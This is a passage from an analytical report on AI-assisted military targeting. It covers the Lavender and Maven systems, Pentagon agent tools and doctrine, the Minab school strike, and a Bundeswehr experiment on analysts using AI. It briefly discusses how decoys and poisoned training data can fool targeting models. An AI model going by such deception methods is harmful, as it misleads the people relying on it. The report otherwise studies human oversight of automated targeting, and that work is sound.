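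Lavender gives people scores. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported on its use in the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war, and that the number depended on the cut-off score. The army had checked a sample by hand, found the system right about 90 per cent of the time and approved its wide use against lower-ranking suspects. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each suspect, mostly to confirm that the suspect was a man.

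At twenty seconds each, checking 37,000 people would take about 206 hours, or just over ten hours for a team of 20. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of those people were not militants. Checking that the target is a man would reveal the error if a woman was using a militant's phone, but not if the target was a man with the same name as a militant or a policeman whose pattern of contacts resembled a militant's.

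The army rejected this account. It told *The Guardian* that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Both accounts may describe the same system, since the officers could have meant a database that combines sources to suggest who belongs to Hamas. The main disagreement is over how much checking took place, and the logs that might settle it are not public.

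Later reporting supported the claim that the army worked in haste. In December 2024 *The New York Times* found that the army had used up much of its pre-war list of vetted targets within days and had turned to an unproven AI-assisted method to find more. It also found that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The army acknowledged changing its rules after the Hamas attack but maintained that it had followed the law. Commanders set the limit of 20, so any account that gives Lavender all the effective authority leaves out a human decision that may have caused more deaths than the system's scores did.

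### Ukraine, NATO and China

Less information is public elsewhere. Ukraine has built its own system, Delta, which combines reports from drones, satellites and soldiers on one map. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional hearing that AI had cut the time needed for some decisions from hours to minutes, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

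Most of the recent news from Ukraine concerns weapons that finish an attack without an operator. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes a report that ten Ukrainian drones, cut off from communications, found and attacked Russian soldiers by themselves. It also describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 and apparently had no antenna for an operator's signals. These cases are at the opposite end of the scale from decision support because no person saw a recommendation.

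NATO's military headquarters bought its own version of Maven in 2025, after members of the alliance took part in one of the 18th Airborne Corps' exercises. There is no public account of the alliance using it to choose targets in combat. For China, the evidence is mostly research papers and procurement notices. Reuters reported in October 2025 that researchers at Xi'an Technological University had used a DeepSeek model to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take planners 48 hours. This research doesn't show which systems Chinese commanders use.

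### Options within seconds

On 25 June 2026 the US Department of War announced Agent Network, a set of software agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems. According to its release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents turn what they find into "clearly presented options for commanders within seconds". Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, are among the contractors, and the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe are partners. The department says that the network does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

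Agent Network may change how the process starts. In the traditional intelligence cycle, a commander asks a question, such as where the enemy will cross the river, and the staff look for an answer. An agent that monitors every feed can raise an issue without being asked and propose, say, three responses. The commander can reject all three, but the agent's output has already determined what the commander considers and when, and another option, such as waiting for a better photograph, may be missing from the list.

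Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* reports an argument by Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP. He argues from complexity theory that a language model performs a limited amount of computation for each word or piece of a word, so some tasks must exceed what it can do reliably. This limits what a model can do in a single short answer, but agents can get around much of the limit by working through many steps or calling ordinary software to do a calculation, as current ones routinely do.

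The other, more practical doubt is about oversight. A defence intelligence security official who was enthusiastic about agents told Defense One that tracking each one's performance was a major challenge and that governing them all would be nearly impossible. If one agent summarises reports, a second uses the summaries to rank threats, and a third drafts options, a commander who wants to know why the shed is on the list has to trace the answer through all three. The department promises rigorous testing but has not published any results.

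The revised targeting doctrine goes further than the tool, with a new chapter on the future that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. The chapter adds that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. Neither kind of system would need a person's approval before acting. Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a summary of the same report, notes that the doctrine also warns forces not to rely too much on AI output without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

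### Does the person who approves still decide?

The official position is that people make the decision. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* also argues that Maven sorts and correlates intelligence, but people still approve the action, and legal review and command authorisation remain essential.

A better argument for this view than the existence of an approval button is that commanders have never checked every target themselves. The general who approved a strike list in 2003 relied on 2,000 people, most of whom the general had never met, to filter the targets. If software now does their sorting, the general's part has barely changed. Twenty people with all the evidence on one map might judge a target better than 2,000 people passing printouts to one another. The commander also still decides what the campaign is for, which kinds of target to attack and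 how much harm to civilians to accept.

Mysyshyn told the September hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," because the person pressing it often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA added that a compressed process makes it hard to establish afterwards whether anyone exercised real judgement. Manson's book describes an army targeting specialist who began as a sceptic but found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the machine had flagged each target. This is one soldier's experience, but experiments on automation bias give reason to expect more like it.

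The comparison with 2003 is also flawed. A general can ask a staff officer why the shed is on the list. In addition, 2,000 people will make different mistakes, some of which their colleagues will notice, whereas one detector makes the same mistake about every shed of that shape. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the hearing that statistical systems can give very different outputs after small changes in the input, and that it may be hard to work out later how a system arrived at a recommendation.

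CSIS maintains that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour or judgement, but almost all its evidence is about speed and labour. To tell whether approvers are really making the decisions, one would want to know how often they refuse a target and whether they refuse the right ones. Neither is public for Maven.

The refusal rate alone could mislead. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong. A reviewer who refuses 50 more or less at random would look independent but stop only two or three of the errors. Another reviewer might refuse only 40 targets and stop 40 errors. A very low rate is also ambiguous, because the reviewer could be tired or the list could contain very few errors.

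On the available evidence, commanders seem to keep effective authority over a campaign's aims and limits, and the Israeli order on civilian casualties shows how much depends on those. But when each target gets only five minutes or 20 seconds of review, most of the effective authority over individual targets probably lies with the models, the records behind them and the people who set the cut-offs. Commanders remain formally responsible for both, including for errors they had no realistic chance of finding.

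The software does not force a commander to approve 5,000 targets a day. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told CNN that the question was how fast to run with scissors, and that the present approach was to sprint, ABC 17 News reported. That speed may be justified for a launcher that will fire in ten minutes, but there is usually time to call whoever wrote the record before approving a strike on a shed that has stood in the same place for 20 years.

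### Rules for weapons and rules for advice

The law of war applies to every strike, regardless of the software used to plan it. The strictest additional US rule on AI and force is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets an operator has selected, but it may point out possible targets and help prioritize them. Maven also points out and prioritizes targets, but it is a separate platform that serves many weapons, so it is unclear how far a rule written for weapons applies to it. Probasco lists the directive first among the policies that guide the military's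 use of AI, so some officials evidently treat it as relevant.

The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon may change. In early June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the department 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for an update because people can't agree on what an autonomous weapon is. But even a perfect definition would leave out the 20-second approval, because a system isn't classed as autonomous if a person presses a button after each recommendation.

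Britain uses a different phrase, "appropriate human oversight", from a 2024 policy on AI across defence, so it covers advice as well as weapons. The Cove, an Australian Army website, cites it alongside the American wording in a discussion of command responsibility. Both wordings use "appropriate" without specifying how long a person must spend reviewing a recommendation.

For decision support, the Pentagon relies mainly on a 2021 memo with six tenets of responsible AI, including real-time monitoring. The official who directed a GAO review noted that this is "a memo" and not a department instruction, according to KIOS's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). GAO surveyed ten officials on ten of more than 300 AI projects. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, but four officials said their project's requirements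 were not aligned with them, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. In 2023, the office that helps teach the tenets had permission to hire ten people. By February 2026 it had filled three of the posts, and GAO thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

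## What happens when operational context is missing

An officer can review a recommendation for as long as the rules require and still approve a mistake if a crucial fact is missing from the screen. In many such cases the model has worked as its designers intended, but they built it to address a narrower question than the one the officer has to decide.

### The model's question and the officer's question

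A learned model that labels buildings estimates P(y | x), the probability of a label y given the inputs x. Here y might be "military", and x might be the building's outline, coordinates and category code. The officer needs P(y | x, c), the probability of the same label given those inputs and the context c, such as a new wall or a change of owner. A standard rule of probability connects the two:

P(y | x) = Σ P(c | x) × P(y | x, c)

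The symbol Σ denotes a sum over every possible context. The model's output is therefore an average over all the situations that produce the same inputs, and the most common situations dominate it.

Suppose a model scores buildings on land that a database lists as part of a base. Nothing separates 95 per cent of these buildings from the base, and 98 per cent of those are military. The other 5 per cent stand behind a wall and have their own street entrance, and only 10 per cent of those are military. The model has no input for walls, so it gives every building the same score:

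0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.936

This model would do well in testing, because 936 of every 1,000 buildings with that score are military. But a building behind a wall has only a 10 per cent chance of being military. Of the 64 civilian buildings in every 1,000, 45 are among the 50 behind walls, so most of the mistakes fall in a group too small to affect the overall accuracy much. A larger model with the same inputs would do no better. Someone has to add the wall to the model's inputs or tell the officer about it.

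### How context goes missing

| What is wrong with the context | Example | Who could put it right |
|---|---|---|
| It is out of date | A record lists a barracks that closed eight years ago | An analyst with a recent image |
| Someone recorded it, but in an unconnected system | A remark that the barracks is now a clinic sits in a tool that targeting staff don't use | Whoever links the two systems |
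| Nobody ever recorded it | Villagers hold a market in an empty depot on Thursdays | A patrol or a local contact |
| It has changed since training | Snow covers vehicles that the model learned to recognise in summer | Engineers with winter images |
| The enemy has falsified it | Inflatable launchers stand in a field | A different kind of sensor, or a spy |
| It concerns purpose | Ceasefire talks open tomorrow morning | The commander or a minister |

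These gaps need different repairs. Linking two databases would recover the remark about the clinic, but not the Thursday market, because nobody wrote that down. A new satellite image taken on a Wednesday would also miss the market, and might make things worse because its recent date would add false confidence that the depot is empty.

### How fast records go out of date

If 1 per cent of sites change use each year and none change back, a record that was right when an analyst wrote it is still right after t years with probability 0.99^t. After ten years that probability is 0.904, so about 96 of every 1,000 such records are wrong.

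| Age of the records | Wrong per 1,000 if 1% of sites change each year | Wrong per 1,000 if 2% change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | 20 |
| 5 years | 49 | 96 |
| 10 years | 96 | 183 |
| 20 years | 182 | 332 |

The real rate isn't public and surely varies by site. A missile silo in the mountains will hardly ever become anything else, while an army building in a growing town might.

In the earlier example, where a wrong strike was nine times as bad as a missed launcher, staff needed a probability above 0.9 to strike. If the probability that a record is correct starts at 1 and falls by 1 per cent a year, it is still just above 0.9 after ten years but below it after eleven. But the confidence level in a database doesn't fall as the record ages unless someone builds software to lower it.

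Mistakes about most changed sites probably don't harm civilians, since striking an empty barracks only wastes a missile. But if one changed site in 20 is now a place where civilians gather, about 5 in every 1,000 ten-year-old records lead to such a place. An officer in a hurry might accept that 0.5 per cent risk for a single building, but an officer who approves all 1,000 has a more than 99 per cent chance of hitting at least one place where civilians gather.

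### New conditions and deliberate deception

A model can misclassify even a current image if it was trained on different ones. The best-known figures for Maven are now old. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that people in the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven, and that Maven's figure fell below 30 per cent in snow. Snow hides the outlines and tracks that a model trained on few snowy images mostly relies on.

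A model's confidence score may not show that context is missing. In 2021 an Air Force general, Daniel Simpson, described an experimental target-recognition program to Defense One. When engineers gave it images from a different sensor at a different angle, it was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time, although its confidence scores suggested about 90 per cent accuracy. Any confidence cut-off below 0.9 would have let most of those errors through.

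In *WILDS*, a set of tests for models in unfamiliar conditions, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) measured something closer to the problem of changed sites. They trained models on satellite images from before 2013 to recognise 62 kinds of land and building use, including military facilities and educational institutions, then tested them on images from 2016 onwards. Accuracy was about 60 per cent on images from the training period and 53 per cent on the newer ones. In Africa, the worst region, it was 32 per cent. Later models, first trained on huge collections of web images, reached about 70 per cent overall and 48 per cent in the worst region, according to the project's public leaderboard, so the gap between the two figures stayed about as wide as before. Current image models are stronger still, but the Pentagon doesn't seem to have published comparable figures for the detectors now in Maven.

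Unlike weather, an enemy can aim at a model's weak points. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies put dummy landing craft in the harbours of south-east England and broadcast radio traffic for an army group that didn't exist, so that photographs and intercepts would agree with each other.

Deception of this kind undermines the usual remedy of adding a second source. In the earlier launcher example, 94 per cent of flags were correct when two independent sensors agreed. Suppose the enemy sets out 600 decoys that each sensor flags as often as it flags real launchers. Both sensors then flag 486 decoys alongside the 162 real launchers, and the share of correct flags drops to about 25 per cent. The sensors still distinguish launchers from ordinary lorries as well as before, but their errors are no longer independent because the same decoys fool both.

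Someone can also corrupt the data before a model is in use. If enough training labels are false, or enough false reports enter the records that a model searches, the model will reproduce the falsehoods. Ordinary testing can miss this, because engineers often test a model on data from the same collection they trained it on. Staff are much more likely to notice if they have a record of where each item came from.

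### What the commander wants

Unlike the other kinds of context, purpose changes only what is worth doing about a building, not the probability that it is a barracks.

The earlier rule for a cut-off weighed B, the harm from leaving a real target alone, against C, the harm from hitting the wrong thing. Now let D be the cost of striking at all, whether or not the target is what the staff believe it to be. If ceasefire talks open in the morning, D might be the collapse of the talks. A strike is then worthwhile only when

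p × B > (1 − p) × C + D, or equivalently p > (C + D) / (B + C)

With B at 10 and C at 90, the cut-off is 0.90 when D is zero and 0.95 when D is 5. When D reaches 10, the cut-off is 1, and no score can justify the strike, even a score of 1 for a correctly identified target. A ranking that omits D will still recommend the target, with the same score as the day before.

Designers can put D into a system if somebody gives them a number for it. But a commander may know only that a minister sounded nervous on the telephone, and the number might change by evening. In the case of the Chinese ship, D included the danger of a war with China. Correcting the report about the cargo would not have measured that danger, which would have been just as real if the report had been true.

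### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation from that September, puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media gave a toll of 168 children and 14 teachers, and Amnesty International counted 156 people, 120 of them children, according to Straight Arrow News.

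The Trump administration at first tried to blame Iran for the strike. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran doesn't have. By 11 March a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. The New York Times (2026) reported that officers at US Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated DIA data. The Washington Post's (2026) own sources confirmed the outline of this account and also thought an intelligence error had probably caused the strike.

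The data was once correct. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base as one compound. By 2016 a fence stood between them and the school had its own entrance. Builders appear to have finished the separating walls and entrances by 2017. A commercial image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. Images from December 2025, two months before the strike, show dozens of people apparently playing in the yard, according to *Culisele atacului american*, an account of CNN's reporting by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3.

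At least one American had noticed changes at the site. In 2019 an intelligence analyst recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the official targeting database, and told one other person. The Los Angeles Times reported that other staff reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody updated the database. In a letter to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine complained that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". Kaine (2026) also asked what formal procedure analysts have for reporting doubts about a target. This is a good question, because an analyst who tells only one colleague may not know of any procedure.

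The reviews are harder to explain than the original record. According to The New York Times, targeting staff were using imagery that had not been updated for seven years. Their last picture would therefore date from about 2019, after the walls and playground were added. If the dates are right, the picture was recent enough to show a school, and the label was older than the picture. Nobody has said publicly what the reviews involved. A reviewer who confirmed only that a building still stood at the coordinates would have renewed the record without checking who used the building.

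### From the record to the launch

The administration wanted an overwhelming opening assault, and planners looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The Revolutionary Guard's navy was a high priority. The Minab site, still classified as one of its facilities, went into Maven with the other candidates and came out among the recommended targets for the first day. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that preparing such lists, including matching targets to the operation's aims, had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts. Maven did much of this work in several minutes.

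The database wrongly listed the school as a base, and software carried that label forward. Nothing public suggests that a learned model was the source of the error. In the notation above, the classification was part of x, while the wall, gate and playground were part of c.

Staff had thousands of records to update before the war and could not finish in time. They began with the targets they considered most dangerous to US forces, such as missile sites and aircraft. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays CNN's report that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets, including the data on the base beside the school, was more than ten years old. Starting with mobile weapons makes military sense because their positions go out of date within hours. But striking a launcher's old position usually just wastes a missile, while striking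 a barracks that has become a school can kill a hundred people. The Minab site was among the first day's targets, but staff had apparently not made checking its record a priority.

The Pentagon's civilian-harm staff, whose job included mapping civilian surroundings, might have supplied the missing context. The Pentagon had expanded this staff after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. According to ProPublica, the expansion included a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, whose supervisors included a former UN war-crimes investigator. Under Hegseth, the department cut these teams by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, though the command later refilled a few posts for the Iran campaign.

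No one from the team reviewed the Minab site. Officials attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a separate decision to keep the team out of planning and operations. Such reviews had become routine but were never compulsory. The officials were unsure whether a review would have raised questions. It probably would have if the team had examined this building, because a playground was visible in commercial images, which is about as easy a case as such a team will get. It is much less certain that one person, or even ten, would have reached the building among a thousand targets.

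It is not public whether the agencies vetted this target. A former senior intelligence official called it "unthinkable" to skip vetting for the opening day of a campaign, and the Los Angeles Times reports that Central Command vetted targets before the war. If the agencies did vet this one, they may have compared its folder with the same database that had produced it.

### Did the system warn anyone?

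News organisations have published two accounts of the last stage, and they suggest different culprits.

According to Bloomberg's sources, some personnel at Central Command relied too heavily on the AI in Maven. On this account, nobody checked for stale or inconsistent intelligence because they expected the software to have flagged it already. The officials couldn't explain where that expectation came from.

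CNN reported in July, citing three people familiar with the decisions, that the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets displayed warnings that some of the intelligence was years old and needed checking again. A senior officer had to approve each flagged target before it could join the strike list. According to the sources, senior commanders gave that approval instead of stopping to check, and two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". Zachary Cohen of CNN, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, repeats the sources' claim that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

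Both accounts could be true, since the staff who trusted Maven may not have been the commanders who overrode the warnings. The accounts may also concern different software. The warnings CNN reported appeared in databases and a target-development platform, and it is unclear whether Maven's users saw them. The warnings were probably limited, too. Software can automatically flag a record that passes a certain age, but noticing that a naval facility has a playground requires a person or program to compare the record with an image. A user could see many age warnings and still assume that the software would catch a playground.

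One error may even have encouraged the other. A commander who believed that Maven was double-checking the intelligence would have found it easier to dismiss a warning about its age. No source has reported this, and only the approval logs could show it.

Age warnings have a weakness that commanders might raise in their own defence. If most records on a list are old, most carry the same warning, which doesn't help anyone find the few that matter. At a change rate of 1 per cent a year, about nine in ten warnings on ten-year-old records would be false alarms. But checking each record would have been fairly quick. If 1,000 records carried a warning and an analyst needed 15 minutes to study a recent image of each site, twenty analysts could have finished in twelve and a half hours. With 5,000 records, they would have needed about two and a half days, working around the clock. Some sites would have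 remained doubtful after such a short look, though probably not one with a football pitch and painted walls.

Palantir replied that neither the data in the system nor the job of spotting flaws in the intelligence was its responsibility, and that nothing showed its product had been at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of what goes into Maven, but said users of such tools often develop a working understanding that differs from the contract.

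The reply is reasonable about who maintains the database but less convincing about what users could be expected to know. Officers who see more than 150 inputs combined on one screen may well assume that something has reconciled them, and few will have read the contract. Several former senior officers now work for Palantir, some inside Central Command's headquarters to keep the software running, so the company was well placed to discover and correct the misunderstanding. It has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, which suggests that the earlier version lacked one because nobody had asked or paid for it, not because it was technically infeasible.

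### The UN findings and the unpublished investigation

The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued within two weeks of the strike that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September, a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in that strike and in another the same day, on a sports complex in Lamerd (Associated Press, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, 2026).

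The mission concluded that the United States had been more than negligent. The New Republic's *U.N. Finds Trump Likely Committed War Crimes in Iran War* quotes its finding that the United States had struck the school "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The mission pointed to public information that would have identified the school and to the failure to update the database.

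The claim about awareness is the most contestable part, and CNN's report is directly relevant to it. If commanders saw warnings, they knew that some records were old. Whether they therefore knew of a substantial risk depends partly on whether the risk is judged for a single building or for the whole list. On the illustrative figures above, the chance that any one old record failed to show a place was full of civilians was about one in 200, but the chance that a list of 1,000 such records contained no such error was below 1 per cent. A critic could fairly argue that a commander had every reason to expect a mistake somewhere on the list, even if the commander could honestly say they had no reason to suspect this building.

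"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court requires, and the mission can't convict anyone. White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly responded that the Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that Iran was the only party to have committed war crimes. President Trump told Fox News in July that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but that he didn't think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

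Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to investigate. The general submitted a report in April, and Central Command has held it since. In June, senators tried to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon handed over the report, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026).

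The Pentagon also left out the third stage of damage assessment, which normally follows a notable strike and in which DIA analysts study all the available imagery and other intelligence. Cohen's sources said that staff completed the first two stages within a week, but that nobody had ordered the third by early July. One source said the Pentagon "was in damage control" and recalled that a 2025 DIA assessment of strikes on Iranian nuclear sites had contradicted the president. A US official told CNN instead that the independent investigation replaced the third stage and took longer because the failures went back years. Either explanation could be right. The sources also made a complaint that is harder to answer, which was that Central Command had restricted what it learned from interviews to a handful of officers while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran. As with the other missing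 context, the lessons of the strike didn't reach the people who needed them.

By mid-October, Hegseth's advisers were telling staff that the report would come out after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said publicly that the investigation was still going on. The House defence policy bill would give the department 30 days after completion to send the report to the House Armed Services Committee, and the Senate's draft has a similar aim. A deadline that starts at completion may achieve little while the department maintains that the work is incomplete. The elections took place on 3 November, and there is still no sign of the report.

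### The software, the data or the command

One way to judge how much each link contributed to the failure is to ask whether the strike would still have happened if that link had held. The answers below are rough judgements based on press accounts, and the report may show that some of them are wrong.

| What went wrong | What could have happened instead | Would it have prevented the strike? |
|---|---|---|
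| The 2019 remark stayed in a separate tool | Someone enters it in the targeting database | Almost certainly |
| Later reviews left the label alone | A reviewer compares the label with the picture | Almost certainly |
| Maven passed the record on | Software compares it with public maps and raises an alert | Probably, if someone acted on the alert |
| Civilian-harm staff never saw the site | They map its surroundings | Probably |
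| Commanders approved records marked as old | They hold back fixed sites until someone checks a recent image | Probably |

Almost any one of these would have been enough, so it makes little sense to divide the blame into shares that add up to 100 per cent, or to treat the failure of command as less serious because the data also failed.

The same kind of data error occurred before Minab, without AI. In May 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told Congress that officers had used a flawed method to locate a Yugoslav military supply office, and that the databases meant to catch such errors still showed the embassy at its old address. An intelligence officer doubted the target and telephoned colleagues, but this did not stop the mission. The case closely resembles Minab, where someone's doubts also failed to get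 through.

The argument for assigning the software a larger share of the responsibility is that, without Maven, the staff could not have prepared so many targets so quickly, and a shorter list would have left more time for each. This is convincing for the campaign as a whole but weaker for this building, because the Revolutionary Guard's navy was a high priority and the site might well have been on a list of 200. Maven seems to have contributed more specifically through the unfounded belief that it was checking the intelligence. That belief was partly a failure of training, which is the command's job, and partly a failure of design, since a screen that doesn't check the age of a record could at least display that age prominently.

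Commanders and their political superiors had the last opportunity to intervene and the widest choice. They set the pace, cut the civilian-harm staff, excluded those who remained and, if CNN's sources are right, approved targets that their own system had marked as unreliable. On present evidence, that makes the command more responsible than the software. Officials who blame AI have an interest in doing so, as does a company that blames the data. But if the approval records show that the warnings never appeared on the screens where commanders approved targets, much more of the responsibility would lie with whoever decided what Maven should display.

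## How working with models changes analysts' judgement

Before the Minab strike, some staff at US Central Command reportedly relied on Maven to detect out-of-date intelligence. One explanation is that working with models weakens people's judgement. Using a model may change the judgement someone makes at the time, for better or worse, and years of use may separately change how well that person can judge without one.

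The immediate and lasting effects of working with a model can be opposite. A driver with satellite navigation crosses an unfamiliar city faster, but after five years may know the streets less well than a colleague who used a map. Researchers can measure the immediate effect by comparing people who have a model with people who don't. To measure the lasting effect, they would have to take the model away from experienced users and test how well those users work without it. Several researchers have made the comparison with soldiers, but nobody seems to have published a study that took a model away from working intelligence analysts.

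### The Bundeswehr experiment

The most direct evidence on the immediate effect comes from the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich, a university run by the German armed forces. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) recruited 30 people from the university's master's course in intelligence. They asked the participants to imagine that it was April 2017, a few days after sarin gas had killed at least 86 people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, and that a commander wanted a written briefing before deciding what to do.

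Everyone worked from the same 50 news articles, a few from French, Russian, Arabic and Persian news sites. Every article contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas", but about a third mentioned the attack only in passing and another third had nothing to do with it. The articles also contradicted one another. Western governments accused the Syrian air force of dropping the gas, while Syria, Russia and Iran said an ordinary bomb had hit a rebel store of the gas.

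Fourteen participants had AI tools and 15 did not, after the researchers excluded one person for technical reasons. All 29 were serving soldiers aged 20 to 33. The AI tools were part of a program called deepCOM and included automatic summaries, a search that answered whole questions and gave references, and labels that picked out people, places, organisations and times. The other group used the same program with a plain keyword search and saw the first words of each paragraph instead of a summary. Both groups had 25 minutes to answer 21 questions, citing a source for each, and then five minutes to rate how likely certain statements were.

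The study counted an answer as correct if it agreed with the answer key produced by seven experienced military analysts. They worked without AI tools or a time limit and took 3 hours and 49 minutes on average.

The group with AI tools scored 18.2 points on average, and the group without them 11.5. The published averages and spreads imply a gap of about 1.1 standard deviations, which is large. A randomly chosen person with the tools would outscore a randomly chosen person without them about 77 per cent of the time. But with only 29 people, the size of the benefit is very uncertain, and a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 points to about 12.

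| Questions | Type of answer | Score with AI tools | Score without | Gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | Short and factual | 3.6 | 2.5 | 45% | 0.002 |
| Task 2 | Longer, open to argument | 2.5 | 2.2 | 14% | 0.37 |
| Task 3 | Short and factual | 3.6 | 2.1 | 67% | under 0.001 |
| Task 4 | Factual, with several parts | 2.1 | 1.4 | 53% | 0.06 |
| Task 5 | Longer, open to argument | 1.7 | 1.0 | 71% | 0.22 |
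| Task 6, first half | Factual, with several parts | 3.2 | 1.4 | 130% | 0.05 |
| Task 6, second half | Longer, open to argument | 1.5 | 0.9 | 73% | 0.38 |
| **All** | | **18.2** | **11.5** | **59%** | **0.007** |

Nitzl and colleagues found no statistically significant benefit from AI tools on the three sets of questions that called for argument, and concluded that AI helps less as information becomes more complex and ambiguous. This is plausible, but their data only weakly support it. On two of those three sets, the group with the tools scored over 70 per cent higher, a bigger proportional gain than on either set of short factual questions. Scores varied so much between people that the study was too small to establish whether these gains were real. Both groups were also running out of time by the later questions, so those scores partly reflected how fast people had worked.

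Two trick questions give better evidence of a weakness. The first was which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed the gas attack, and the answer was "none". The second was what signs pointed to a conventional explosion without a release of gas, and an acceptable answer was "nothing". The AI search got both wrong because it always found a passage that looked like an answer. A current model would probably be better at reporting that the documents contained no answer.

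Nitzl and colleagues don't report how many participants copied the wrong answers, which would have been a direct measure of excessive trust. But the group with AI tools did worse than the other on only one of the 21 questions, so it did better on at least one trick question although its search had given a wrong answer. Some of its members must have read the articles themselves.

The tools also brought people's estimates of likelihood closer to the experts', with an average deviation of 0.85 standard deviations, compared with 1.04 without the tools (p = 0.047). The experts considered it "highly unlikely" that the gas was anything other than sarin, chlorine or a mixture of the two. The group with the tools mostly agreed, while the group without them averaged "unlikely". Despite their better answers, people with the tools were no more confident. This is mildly reassuring, since a tool that raised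 confidence more than accuracy would be dangerous.

In the preprint, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2024) name Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, as a partner in developing deepCOM. One of the four authors worked there, although they declare no conflict of interest in the published article. The connection is a reason to want an independent replication, though it doesn't invalidate a randomised experiment. It may also help to explain their generous reading of the timings. They compare the experts' 3 hours and 49 minutes with the tool users' 30 minutes and infer that AI can save time. But the group without AI also took 30 minutes, because the researchers stopped everyone then.

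The participants were students who worked on one scenario using only text. The experiment therefore shows that AI tools can help inexperienced people find facts in a hurry. It doesn't show how the tools would affect the work of a specialist who has followed Syria for ten years, or of anyone deciding between two governments' conflicting accounts.

### Following the machine and ignoring it

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine did not flag. An analyst who confirms a model's wrong label on a tractor makes an error of commission, and one who overlooks a launcher because the model drew no box around it makes an error of omission. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

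Aversion to automated systems can also kill people. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

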